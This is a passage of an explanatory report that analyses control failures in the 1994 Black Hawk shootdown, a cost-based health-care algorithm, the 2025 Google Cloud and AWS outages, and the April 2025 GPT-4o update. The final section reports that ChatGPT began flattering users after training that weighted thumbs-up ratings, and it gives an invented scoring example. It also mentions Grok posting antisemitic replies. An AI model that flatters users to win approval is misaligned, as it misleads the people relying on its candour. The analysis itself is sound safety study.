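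The radar crews had their own mistaken belief, that helicopters flew no further than Zakhu. One controller normally handed an aircraft to another when it entered the no-fly zone. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters because they expected them to be inside for only a few minutes, and they had no written procedure for helicopters. The Black Hawks had often flown far into the zone over the previous three years, but the crews seldom learned of their mistake because nothing bad happened on those flights.

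This belief reached many people. The Air Force had 28 radar crews, according to GAO, and they rotated through Turkey for about 30 days at a time. Planners foresaw that newcomers' training would lag behind actual practice, so permanent instructors flew with each new crew on its first mission. On 14 April the crew was flying its first mission together, but one instructor was taking a break and the other had gone to the rest area.

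Leveson doubts that the instructors' presence would have made much difference, because the crew was following established practice. One controller testified that when they arrived, an instructor had said of the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." The instructors were supposed to guard against outdated beliefs, but they were passing one on to each new crew.

### The wrong code and the radio list

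About two years before the shootdown, the air component told all aircrews to change one of their electronic identification codes on entering the no-fly zone. The order printed at Incirlik included this instruction, but the version sent electronically to the Army at Diyarbakir did not. Army crews therefore had an outdated process model of the rules, and every crew in the helicopter unit used the wrong code. Radar controllers noticed the wrong code for months but did not correct the crews. The error did no harm until a fighter pilot used the code to decide whether a helicopter was friendly.

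The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the F-15s had received no reply to that query because of the wrong code. GAO rejected this, citing a later Air Force analysis. It found that the F-15s' equipment should have shown a reply on several attempts, whatever the code, at the settings the pilots said they had used. The pilots also tried a more secure signal that the change of code did not affect, and nobody has fully explained why that failed. The lead pilot first said that this signal had produced a friendly reply, then said nine days later that the reply had lasted only a second. A whole unit had received the wrong code for two years, but the error may not have contributed to the accident.

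The radio list is also a weaker cause than it first looks. F-15 radios jumped rapidly between frequencies to prevent jamming. A standing order required pilots to use an ordinary mode when certain aircraft without this equipment were in the zone, but the list of those aircraft omitted the Black Hawk. One of the two helicopters had a compatible radio, but the air component had refused to supply the codes it needed because some other Army helicopters still had older equipment.

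Joan Piper, whose child died in the shootdown, attended the hearings and wrote a book about the accident. She reports that the general testified that the helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft in transit as a safety measure, because their radios were older. The people who wrote the F-15 procedures did not know about this decision, so their process model was wrong. The omission from the list affected both the F-15 pilots and the Black Hawk crews they might need to call.

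Fighters and helicopters seldom needed to talk to each other, so most flights gave no sign of the problem. The one warning came in October 1993, when helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and asked for a way to speak to the fighter pilots. The shootdown happened during an interception in which both sides needed to talk. The helicopter pilots got new radios only afterward.

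Adding the Black Hawk to the list would probably not have prevented the accident. The F-15 pilots did not know there was a helicopter crew to call, and the Black Hawks were listening on another frequency. If both had used the same frequency and the ordinary mode, the helicopter crews might have heard the lead pilot report a contact at their own position, but the mountains could still have blocked the signal.

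### Errors by the pilots and the radar crew

None of this required the F-15 pilots to fire. The lead pilot passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and looked at them for three or four seconds. When investigators re-created the pass, test pilots could not identify a Black Hawk or see any of its six American flags. The wingman had an even worse view and did not tell the lead pilot that he could not identify the aircraft.

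The pilots' training also contributed. In their last recognition training, 5 per cent of the slides showed helicopters. The helicopter photographs they had seen were taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the large external fuel tanks that made it look like a Hind. Many other pilots had the same flawed training, though, and it doesn't explain why these two fired after such a brief look.

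The F-15 pilots also did not report to the command officer, which the standing order required. GAO found that other F-15 pilots had ignored a command officer's order to break off an interception about a week before the shootdown. At a meeting afterward, the air component's director of operations told a representative of the F-15 pilots that the command officer's word was final. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting.

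Officials told GAO there was no reason to hurry. The mission director estimated that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later, and the general thought the F-15 pilots wanted to shoot down an enemy before their rivals arrived, though that motive is impossible to prove.

The radar crew had several chances to intervene. When the helicopters disappeared behind mountains, one officer marked their last known position on a supervisor's screen, but the supervisor did not respond and the mark vanished after a minute. Another controller removed the helicopters' symbol about a minute after the F-15 pilots reported entering the zone. By the time the lead pilot made his second report, the radar crew's aircraft was again receiving friendly signals from the helicopters, but nobody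 told him.

The command officer had the authority to stop the attack. He heard the lead pilot say "engaged" but thought it meant the fighters were going down to look. He also believed the helicopters had landed, and he could not read the symbols on his radar screen. GAO therefore found it difficult to say whether the outcome would have differed if the pilots had reported to him.

### Which flaws reached widely

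| Flaw | Goal or process model | Reach | Time before the shootdown | Part in the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to coordinate helicopters with fighters | Goal | Both services' flying units | About 31 months on paper, perhaps 3 or 4 in practice | Large |
| Fighter pilots' orders gave no helicopter times | Process model | F-15 crews; F-16 squadrons found the times themselves | Unknown | Large |
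| Radar crews expected helicopters to stay near Zakhu | Process model | Potentially all 28 radar crews | Unknown | Large |
| The Army's daily order lacked the new code | Process model | Every Army helicopter crew | About 2 years | Doubtful |
| The radio list omitted the Black Hawk | Process model | F-15 and Black Hawk crews | Unknown | Small on its own |
| The lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds | Process model | 26 people in two helicopters | About 2 minutes | Direct |

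The case largely supports the prediction about reach. The flaws at levels above the pilots affected whole units, and some had existed for months or years, while the lead pilot's mistake affected two helicopters and did its damage almost at once. But a flaw's reach was a poor guide to its importance, since the wrong code affected every Army crew and may have made no difference to the outcome.

Some problems affected only this crew or this flight. The radar crew had received one simulator session instead of the two it was due. That day, a broken console forced one controller to move away from the colleague who should have taken over the helicopters. Scott Snook, in an earlier book on the shootdown, blames the move for their failure to communicate. Leveson points out that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side.

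Despite these widely shared flaws, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, because several things had to go wrong together for one to happen. The helicopters had to be deep in the zone during the search, the electronic identification had to fail, and the fighter pilots had to fire without asking the command officer. If F-16s had made the search, their pilots would probably have known about the helicopters.

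Some of the flaws were diagnosed faster than Reason's account would suggest. According to GAO, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours. The accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported in six weeks, tracing the accident to unclear guidance from the task force. The accident killed 26 people, and a smaller failure might not get this much attention. Even so, the board's report did not mention the decision to keep the helicopters on another frequency.

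A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people attributed the accident to the radar crew's inaccurate picture of the area and the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters. It concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger Air Force problem, but it recommended retraining and recertifying every Air Force radar crew, which only makes sense if other crews might have made the same mistake.

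## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Researchers found that a scoring system used in American health care had the wrong goal. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients who needed extra care, but it ranked people by how much their care was likely to cost. In northern Iraq, by contrast, the goal at the top of the chain of command was sound and the mistakes arose below it.

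Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the system at one large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely examine such commercial software, but this team had the scores, the data used to produce them and the patients' later medical records. They did not name the manufacturer, which Undark identified in *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

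### How the score chose patients

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complex illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get a place.

At the hospital in the study, the software used the previous year's insurance claims to score patients. The data included their age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not their race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors information about them and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. Doctors received no prompt about patients below that level. The software was thus a high-level controller, and the doctors and programme staff were subordinate controllers.

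The score predicted the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was meant to stand in for need, since sicker people on average receive more care. But equally sick people do not always receive the same amount of care. Black patients in the study cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or struggle to get away from work and children. Trust also seems to matter. In a randomized trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to White doctors.

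The flaw was in the software's goal of predicting spending. Even with perfect predictions of next year's spending, the software would have ranked a sick person who rarely saw a doctor below a healthier person who went often. The goal came from a false belief, held by the people who designed and bought the software, that spending was an equally good guide to everyone's need.

Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates for the whole market. Slides about the study from SCAN Health Plan, an insurer, put the figure for this product alone at 70 million patients a year. *Racial Bias in Hospitals Linked to UnitedHealth Group's Algorithm* reports, citing Optum's website, that more than 50 organisations used it. These figures count people with a score and organisations with the software. The number of people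 the flaw harmed is unknown and must be much smaller, because most patients would miss the top group under any ranking.

### The gap at equal scores

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, or about 100,000 patient-years (one patient observed for one year). The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same results afterwards. If R is the score and Y is the result of interest, the score passes this test when

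average Y at score R among Black patients = average Y at score R among White patients

Statisticians say that such a score is calibrated across the two groups. Whether the software passes depends on what Y is:

| Result (Y) | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
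| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same gap, with worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from other studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

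To see how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a sample of this size, that group contains about 3,000 patient-years, so those of Black patients would rise from about 530 to about 1,400.

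The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures how far the list was from one based on illness, and a better score would close only part of that gap.

### Why checks confirmed the wrong goal

People usually check a prediction by comparing it with what happened. This software predicted cost, and it did well when checked against actual cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, but it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

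Feedback measured against a flawed goal makes the goal look correct, as it did for the thermostat set to 28 degrees. A mistaken training signal can cause the same problem in a chatbot, as it did in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

More accurate cost predictions can make the harm worse. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year one will cost $9,000 and the other, who lives far from a clinic, will cost $7,200. The programme takes anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. A model that uses only diagnoses predicts the average, $8,100, for both, so both get in. A better model also uses their past visits and predicts each cost exactly. This cuts the average error from $900 to zero but excludes the second patient, who is just as sick as the first.

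*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tests this effect on data from the Obermeyer study. The researchers trained simple and complex models to predict future cost, then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that when cost is the only available target, leaving out some information can make a score both fairer and better at predicting illness.

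The extra care may also distort the feedback. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports that the error in using cost to measure illness differed between enrolled patients and everyone else, perhaps because closer medical supervision leads to more spending. The software uses past costs, so enrolment could raise a patient's next score, while a patient the programme missed would continue to have low costs. Each year's selections would then make the previous year's look correct. This loop is plausible, but the re-analysis did not measure it.

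Individual doctors saw only their own patients' scores and had little chance of noticing an average gap of one chronic condition. Finding the pattern required combining thousands of scores with medical records and comparing them by race. The software did not use race as an input, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the gap.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost-based score, that compliance staff may not have known how to test for that effect, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could mean a patient had received too little treatment.

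Yet researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news outlet STAT, found that none of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities.

Since the flaw affected every score, the harm probably began with the first list that any hospital drew up, but it was hard to notice because the patients left out looked like people who did not need help. The study's records begin in 2013, and the researchers submitted their article in March 2019, so finding the flaw took at least five years. It probably took longer, because the software may have been in use before 2013.

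### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, each to predict a different outcome. They tested the models on the remaining third and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
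|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 per cent. All three models used the same kind of data and none used race, so the difference came from what they were trained to predict. The 26.7 per cent is a more realistic guide to what a new score could achieve than the simulation's 46.5 per cent.

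*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others, recommends checking an algorithm's target before its inputs. In a passage that *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) reproduces, they write that a mistaken target is a far more common source of bias than the other source they describe.

### Whether cost was a reasonable target

Optum told Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost predictor because one health system had used it incorrectly. The company said it recommended the software for estimating future costs, and that the software was not biased when customers used it for that.

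Obermeyer agreed that the software predicted cost equally well for both groups. But he disputed that only one hospital had misused it, saying that everybody knew it predicted cost and everybody used it to predict risk. Ross supports him, having found at least half a dozen other common products that similarly predicted cost and that their developers advertised as a way to direct help to the neediest patients. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also reports that models trained to predict high spending in a national survey inherited a similar bias.

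The dispute is partly about who was responsible for making sure that cost reflected need. Optum was responsible for the accuracy of the cost predictions, and hospitals were responsible for their patients, but neither seems to have checked whether the score tracked illness equally well in both groups. In Leveson's terms, equal accuracy across the groups was a constraint that nobody enforced.

Cost is the real target for some users. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce total spending. Obermeyer and colleagues called the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, since care management aims partly to save money and the most expensive patients might benefit most.

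Even a hospital that cared only about money could have chosen a better target than total cost. Care-management programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, but they work mainly by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital. The top group selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 per cent of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost, and included one and a half times as many Black patients.

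Illness is an imperfect target too. A count of chronic conditions does not show how severe each one is, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Those missed diagnoses would make the true gap larger than the study's figures. Health systems also assumed that the people with the greatest needs would gain most from the programme, which the study did not test. Ideally, a hospital would know how much each patient would benefit, but neither cost nor illness measures that directly.

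### Whether doctors corrected the score

Optum also stressed that doctors, not the software, made the decisions. The Washington Post (2019) quoted a spokesman who said the company tells customers never to treat such tools as a substitute for a doctor's expertise. The hospital's records can be used to check how much doctors' decisions changed the outcome.

The programme enrolled patients in 1.3 per cent of the sample's patient-years, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. The researchers compared this with a simulation that enrolled the same number of patients at each score level but chose them at random. In the simulation, 18.3 per cent were Black, and according to the study's test, chance could easily explain the difference.

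If the hospital had instead enrolled the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, 26.9 per cent would have been Black. The hospital could therefore have made a large correction without changing the scores, but it did not. The patients it enrolled had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 per cent for the random draw and 6.4 per cent for the patients with the most predicted illness.

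The doctors were not entirely free to choose, because eligibility also depended on factors such as the patient's practice and continuous insurance. Some may also have had good reasons that the data don't show, such as a patient's refusal. Still, human review of a list is a weaker safeguard against people left off it than against people wrongly put on it, because a doctor who receives a list of high-scoring patients can easily remove someone who doesn't need help but has to think of the missing patients unprompted.

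### What the manufacturer and regulators did

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the software's data and training method but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

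This is strong evidence that the flaw reached well beyond one hospital, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The improvement, however, came from an experiment. The researchers began working unpaid with the company and hoped to include the changes in a future version. Patients would benefit only when hospitals adopted that version. In public, Optum was less accepting and called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", according to Healthcare Finance News.

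On 25 October 2019, the date of the study's journal issue, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to either stop using the algorithm or show that it did not discriminate, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The regulators do not appear to have published a result.

In a later memo, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the memo concerns underwriting and pricing, the decisions about whom to insure and how much to charge. A hospital makes a different kind of decision when it chooses patients for extra care.

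Congress responded in 2020 by asking the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health-care algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. That description fits some medical formulas that adjust for race better than it fits this software, which left race out.

Health systems still use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management, according to *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites the same 2019 estimate of 200 million people. The researchers re-examined the score using synthetic records that imitate those in the original study. They converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. But it predicted too little illness for about a third of patient-years, those of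 the sickest patients, and too much for the rest, so the errors cancelled out.

Black patients were over-represented in the under-predicted third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Auditors therefore need to measure illness instead of cost to find this flaw, but they can still miss it if they average over all patients. The records imitate patients from 2013 to 2015, so the audit doesn't show whether a hospital's current product has the same problem. A hospital could check this itself without the manufacturer's code, because the method needs only the scores, the patients' data and their later health.

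## Two cloud outages caused by automated control systems in 2025

The flaw in the health-care score went unnoticed for at least five years. In 2025, mistakes in two other automated systems, one at Google Cloud and one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), quickly stopped the services that depended on them. Engineers traced each failure to its immediate source within an hour. Google Cloud and AWS rent out computing power and storage, which many businesses use to run their websites and apps.

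Neither system used AI, but each was a high-level controller whose output a great many machines followed without a person checking it. Both companies published detailed reports. Outsiders could see when services failed, but the companies are the only source for when their engineers understood the problem.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A customer's program uses Google's cloud by sending it requests, for example to open a stored file. Before Google carries out a request, a program named Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region, a group of data centres in one part of the world, runs its own copy of Service Control and keeps its own database of rules. When a rule changes in one database, the others copy the change almost immediately.

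Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a new kind of quota check that Google added on 29 May. Engineers released the code one region at a time, which normally exposes a fault before it spreads. But the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so the release reached every region without that part ever running.

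That part had no instructions for handling missing data. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. Google said a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers. The engineers had included an emergency switch to turn the new check off.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, and within seconds every region had a copy. In each region, Service Control read the record, ran the new check, crashed on a blank field, restarted and crashed again, and Google's systems rejected customers' requests.

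Engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The emergency switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Programs usually avoid this by waiting a random and increasingly long time before each retry, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

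The fault reached beyond Service Control to more than 70 cloud products and ten office products, including Gmail and Google Docs, according to the Google status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). The last product to recover, at 6:18 p.m., was the one that runs customers' AI models. Virtual machines that were already running kept working.

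According to the Associated Press' *Massive Google Cloud outage disrupts popular internet services* (2025), tens of thousands of users of Spotify, Discord and other platforms noticed problems. TechTarget reported that many services of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also failed.

The time to first harm depends on which mistake we count from. The faulty code went unused for 14 days. The blank record caused harm within about six minutes at most, since Google's documents variously give 10:45, 10:49 and 10:51 as the start of the outage. In Reason's terms, the code was the latent condition and the record was the trigger. The record was also a mistake, and its origin is still unclear. Google first attributed the outage to "an invalid automated quota update", but its full report does not identify who or what wrote the blank fields.

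Service Control's goal of enforcing the rules was correct, but its process model was flawed because the rules it held were incomplete. The missing error handling was a separate fault in the program's procedure. Google had released the code in stages but sent the data everywhere at once, and has since promised to send out such data in stages too.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses for many of its own products. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. In each AWS region, including northern Virginia, the addresses belong to hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests among servers. The number and capacity of the load balancers change often, so AWS uses software to keep its DNS records current.

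AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of this software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans that list which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plans to the directory. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one group fails. The arrangement resembles a manager agent with three workers, except that all three do the same job.

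Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the failure in more detail at an AWS conference, and Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript. The Enactors take turns at updating each address, and one that misses its turn waits and tries again. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it. It then missed its turn several times in a row and fell far behind.
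2. The Planner kept writing new plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally got its turn at DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in force.

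DynamoDB's main address in the region was now empty. The directory answered requests for it normally, with no error message and no address.

Every plan was correct when the Planner wrote it. The first Enactor's check was also correct when made, but it was out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. The Enactor would have discarded its own plan if its process model had correctly identified the plan in force, so the flaw was in that model. The same kind of mistake developed here over a few missed turns and in northern Iraq over years, as the task force's old operations plan stopped matching its mission.

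Normally the next plan would have filled the address again. But with each update, an Enactor also stores a pointer to the plan being replaced so that operators can go back to it, and the directory accepts both changes or neither. That plan no longer existed, so the pointer had nothing to point to and every Enactor's updates failed.

The three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a data centre, but they all ran the same code and depended on the same deleted plan. Having three also made this failure possible, because a single Enactor would have applied its plans one after another.

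The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. AWS says its engineers had traced it to the state of the directory by 12:38 a.m. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard recalls hundreds of alarms going off in his team alone. One of them pointed directly to the cause, but it was lost among the others. The records had long random labels that were hard for tired people to read, and many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access to the database over the next 15 minutes.

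Other services took much longer to recover. AWS's server-rental service tracks each physical machine through a lease that it renews every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. When the database returned, the service tried to renew them all, but they expired again before it could finish, and it made no progress until engineers restarted some of its machines. Servers that customers had already rented kept running, but launches of new ones did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m.

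The outage also disrupted Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, as well as call-centre software and some customers' sign-ins. Customers could not open support cases either. AWS's support site had moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account information began returning invalid data. The site could work around that system if it failed to respond, but it accepted the invalid data and locked out legitimate users.

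Nearly all the direct damage was in one region, although some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for the first hour and a half. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), from the internet-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected and gives the length of the disruption as more than 15 hours, compared with AWS's own figure of about 14 and a half.

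AWS found the missing addresses in about 50 minutes but took up to two days to diagnose the flaw itself. By 5:38 a.m. it had switched off the Planner and Enactors in every region, because they all ran the same software and the failure could have happened anywhere. Howard said the team knew at that point that the timing of competing updates was to blame but did not know the exact sequence. AWS had fixed and tested the software by 22 October and turned it back on everywhere by 28 October.

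Nobody has published when the flaw began. The team later built a mathematical model of the original design and found that the design was correct, but the code had departed from it in small ways over time. The Enactors had taken turns this way for years, so the flaw may have been old. Howard also said that most new plans came from routine changes that could have waited hours, and that with fewer plans the failure would never have surfaced.

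### Sudden harm and scattered harm

Total failure is much easier to detect than a small rise in errors. In the invented company with 500 AI workers, a rule that raised the failure rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent took about nine days to detect. If a rule made every task fail, the first four tasks would fail within about 35 seconds. At the usual 1 per cent failure rate, four tasks in a row would all fail by chance only once in 100 million times.

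Simultaneous failure also makes the cause easier to find. When copies of a program crash in every region within minutes of each other, engineers can rule out a broken machine in one data centre and look for a recent change in something the copies share. The hospitals that used the health-care score had no sudden failure to investigate, because the harm was spread over many patients and years.

The AWS outage included a smaller example of scattered harm. From 5:30 a.m., some customers of another AWS service, which provides load balancers for websites, had more failed connections than usual. An automatic health check was testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. It marked working equipment as faulty, removed it from the directory, and put it back when the next check succeeded. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after it began, and engineers stopped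 the automatic removals at 9:36. The comparison is imperfect because staff were already dealing with a much larger emergency.

*Understanding, detecting and localizing partial failures in large system software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) provides better evidence from 100 cases in which part of a program stopped working while the rest carried on. Engineers took a median of 6 days and 5 hours to diagnose them. In 15 per cent of cases the failure was silent, for example when a program lost data or gave wrong results without an error message. Specific conditions, inputs or faults elsewhere triggered 71 per cent of the failures, which helps explain why testing had missed them.

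Lou and colleagues did not compare these cases with total failures. Comparing their median with Google's ten minutes would exaggerate the difference, because Google's engineers were looking for the quickest way to stop the crashes. The two days AWS took to find and fix the exact fault are closer to a fair comparison, though that work had the attention that follows a disaster. The study also leaves out failures that nobody diagnosed, so the true delay for partial failures is probably longer.

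A total failure can disable the tools investigators need. Google's public status page ran on the systems that had crashed, so Google posted its first notice at 11:46 a.m. Pacific time, about an hour after the outage began and some 50 minutes after its engineers had found the cause. Some customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud too. Others could see the effects but had no explanation. *Incident Review*, from the software hosting company GitLab, records that the company's alerts all went off at 11:06 a.m. and that its on-duty engineer got more than 17 calls within minutes. Still, so many services failed together that Ventrata was telling its customers about trouble at Google Cloud 19 minutes before Google's notice.

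Sudden harm shortens the time to diagnosis, but a flaw that has not yet caused harm can go unnoticed. Google engineers described such a case in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, that applied Leveson's STAMP to Google's own systems. One Google program compares each internal service's use of computing capacity with its quota, and cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less.

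In 2021 this program received figures that greatly understated a critical service's usage, so it calculated a quota far below the service's needs. It delayed the cut for several weeks because its designers had added a waiting period to let people intervene if a cut was wrong.

| Fault | Reach | Time to first harm | Time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025: policy record with blank fields | Every region and more than 70 cloud products | Minutes from the record, 14 days from the faulty code | 10 minutes |
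| AWS, October 2025: old plan replaced a newer one | One region, with some effects elsewhere | Unknown, possibly years | 50 minutes for the empty address, up to 2 days for the flaw |
| AWS, October 2025: health check removed working equipment | Some customers' load balancers in one region | Unknown | At least 82 minutes |
| Google, 2021: quota cut too far | One critical service and whatever relied on it | Several weeks | Not published |

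But the program did not notify anyone that a cut was pending. When the weeks had passed, it applied the lower quota, and a significant outage followed. The service had run normally until then, so only a message about the pending cut could have exposed the mistake.

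## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and the July 2025 Grok instructions

A faulty update to a chatbot can do harm while the service runs normally, unlike the Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services failures, which customers could detect within minutes. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the training of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally restored old instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok posted antisemitic replies.

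OpenAI withdrew its update in about five days, and xAI switched off Grok's replies after 16 hours. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the two companies.

### Who controls whom

In both cases the company with its software was the controller, and the running copies of the model were its subordinate controllers.

This fits a standing instruction well, since every copy of the model works under the same text, much as every F-15 crew over Iraq flew under the same order. A copy may also fail to follow the instruction because it conflicts with the model's training or the user's request.

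A training signal is less like a command. A command normally goes to an existing subordinate, who can compare it with what he or she knows, but training changes the model itself. The copies that talk to users never receive the score. They have only the habits it produced, which may differ from what the developers meant to reward.

The copies also share those habits, so they are unlikely to correct one another. The F-16 squadrons over Iraq, by contrast, found the helicopter times that were missing from their orders. The DC-10's cargo door is a closer comparison, because every aircraft of that type had the same flaw.

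In this control structure, the company wants to control how the chatbot treats users, and users' ratings are feedback on that treatment. If the company trains the model to earn high ratings, the feedback becomes part of the goal. The model could then raise its ratings without treating users better, just as a thermostat designed to get a good reading could warm only the air around its sensor.

### How user ratings weakened a safeguard

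OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Training combines several reward signals, for example whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

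An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, U its score from user ratings, and w the weight on the ratings:

total score = (1 − w) × P + w × U

Suppose the candid answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, while the flattering answer has P = 0.5 and U = 0.9.

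| Weight on user ratings (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w passes 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Each change passes when its team tests it alone, because the candid answer still scores higher at 0.3. Together, the changes raise w to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery.

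This resembles OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem in combination. The company did not publish its weights, and some of the changes may have worked differently. For example, it had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

### Why the tests approved the update

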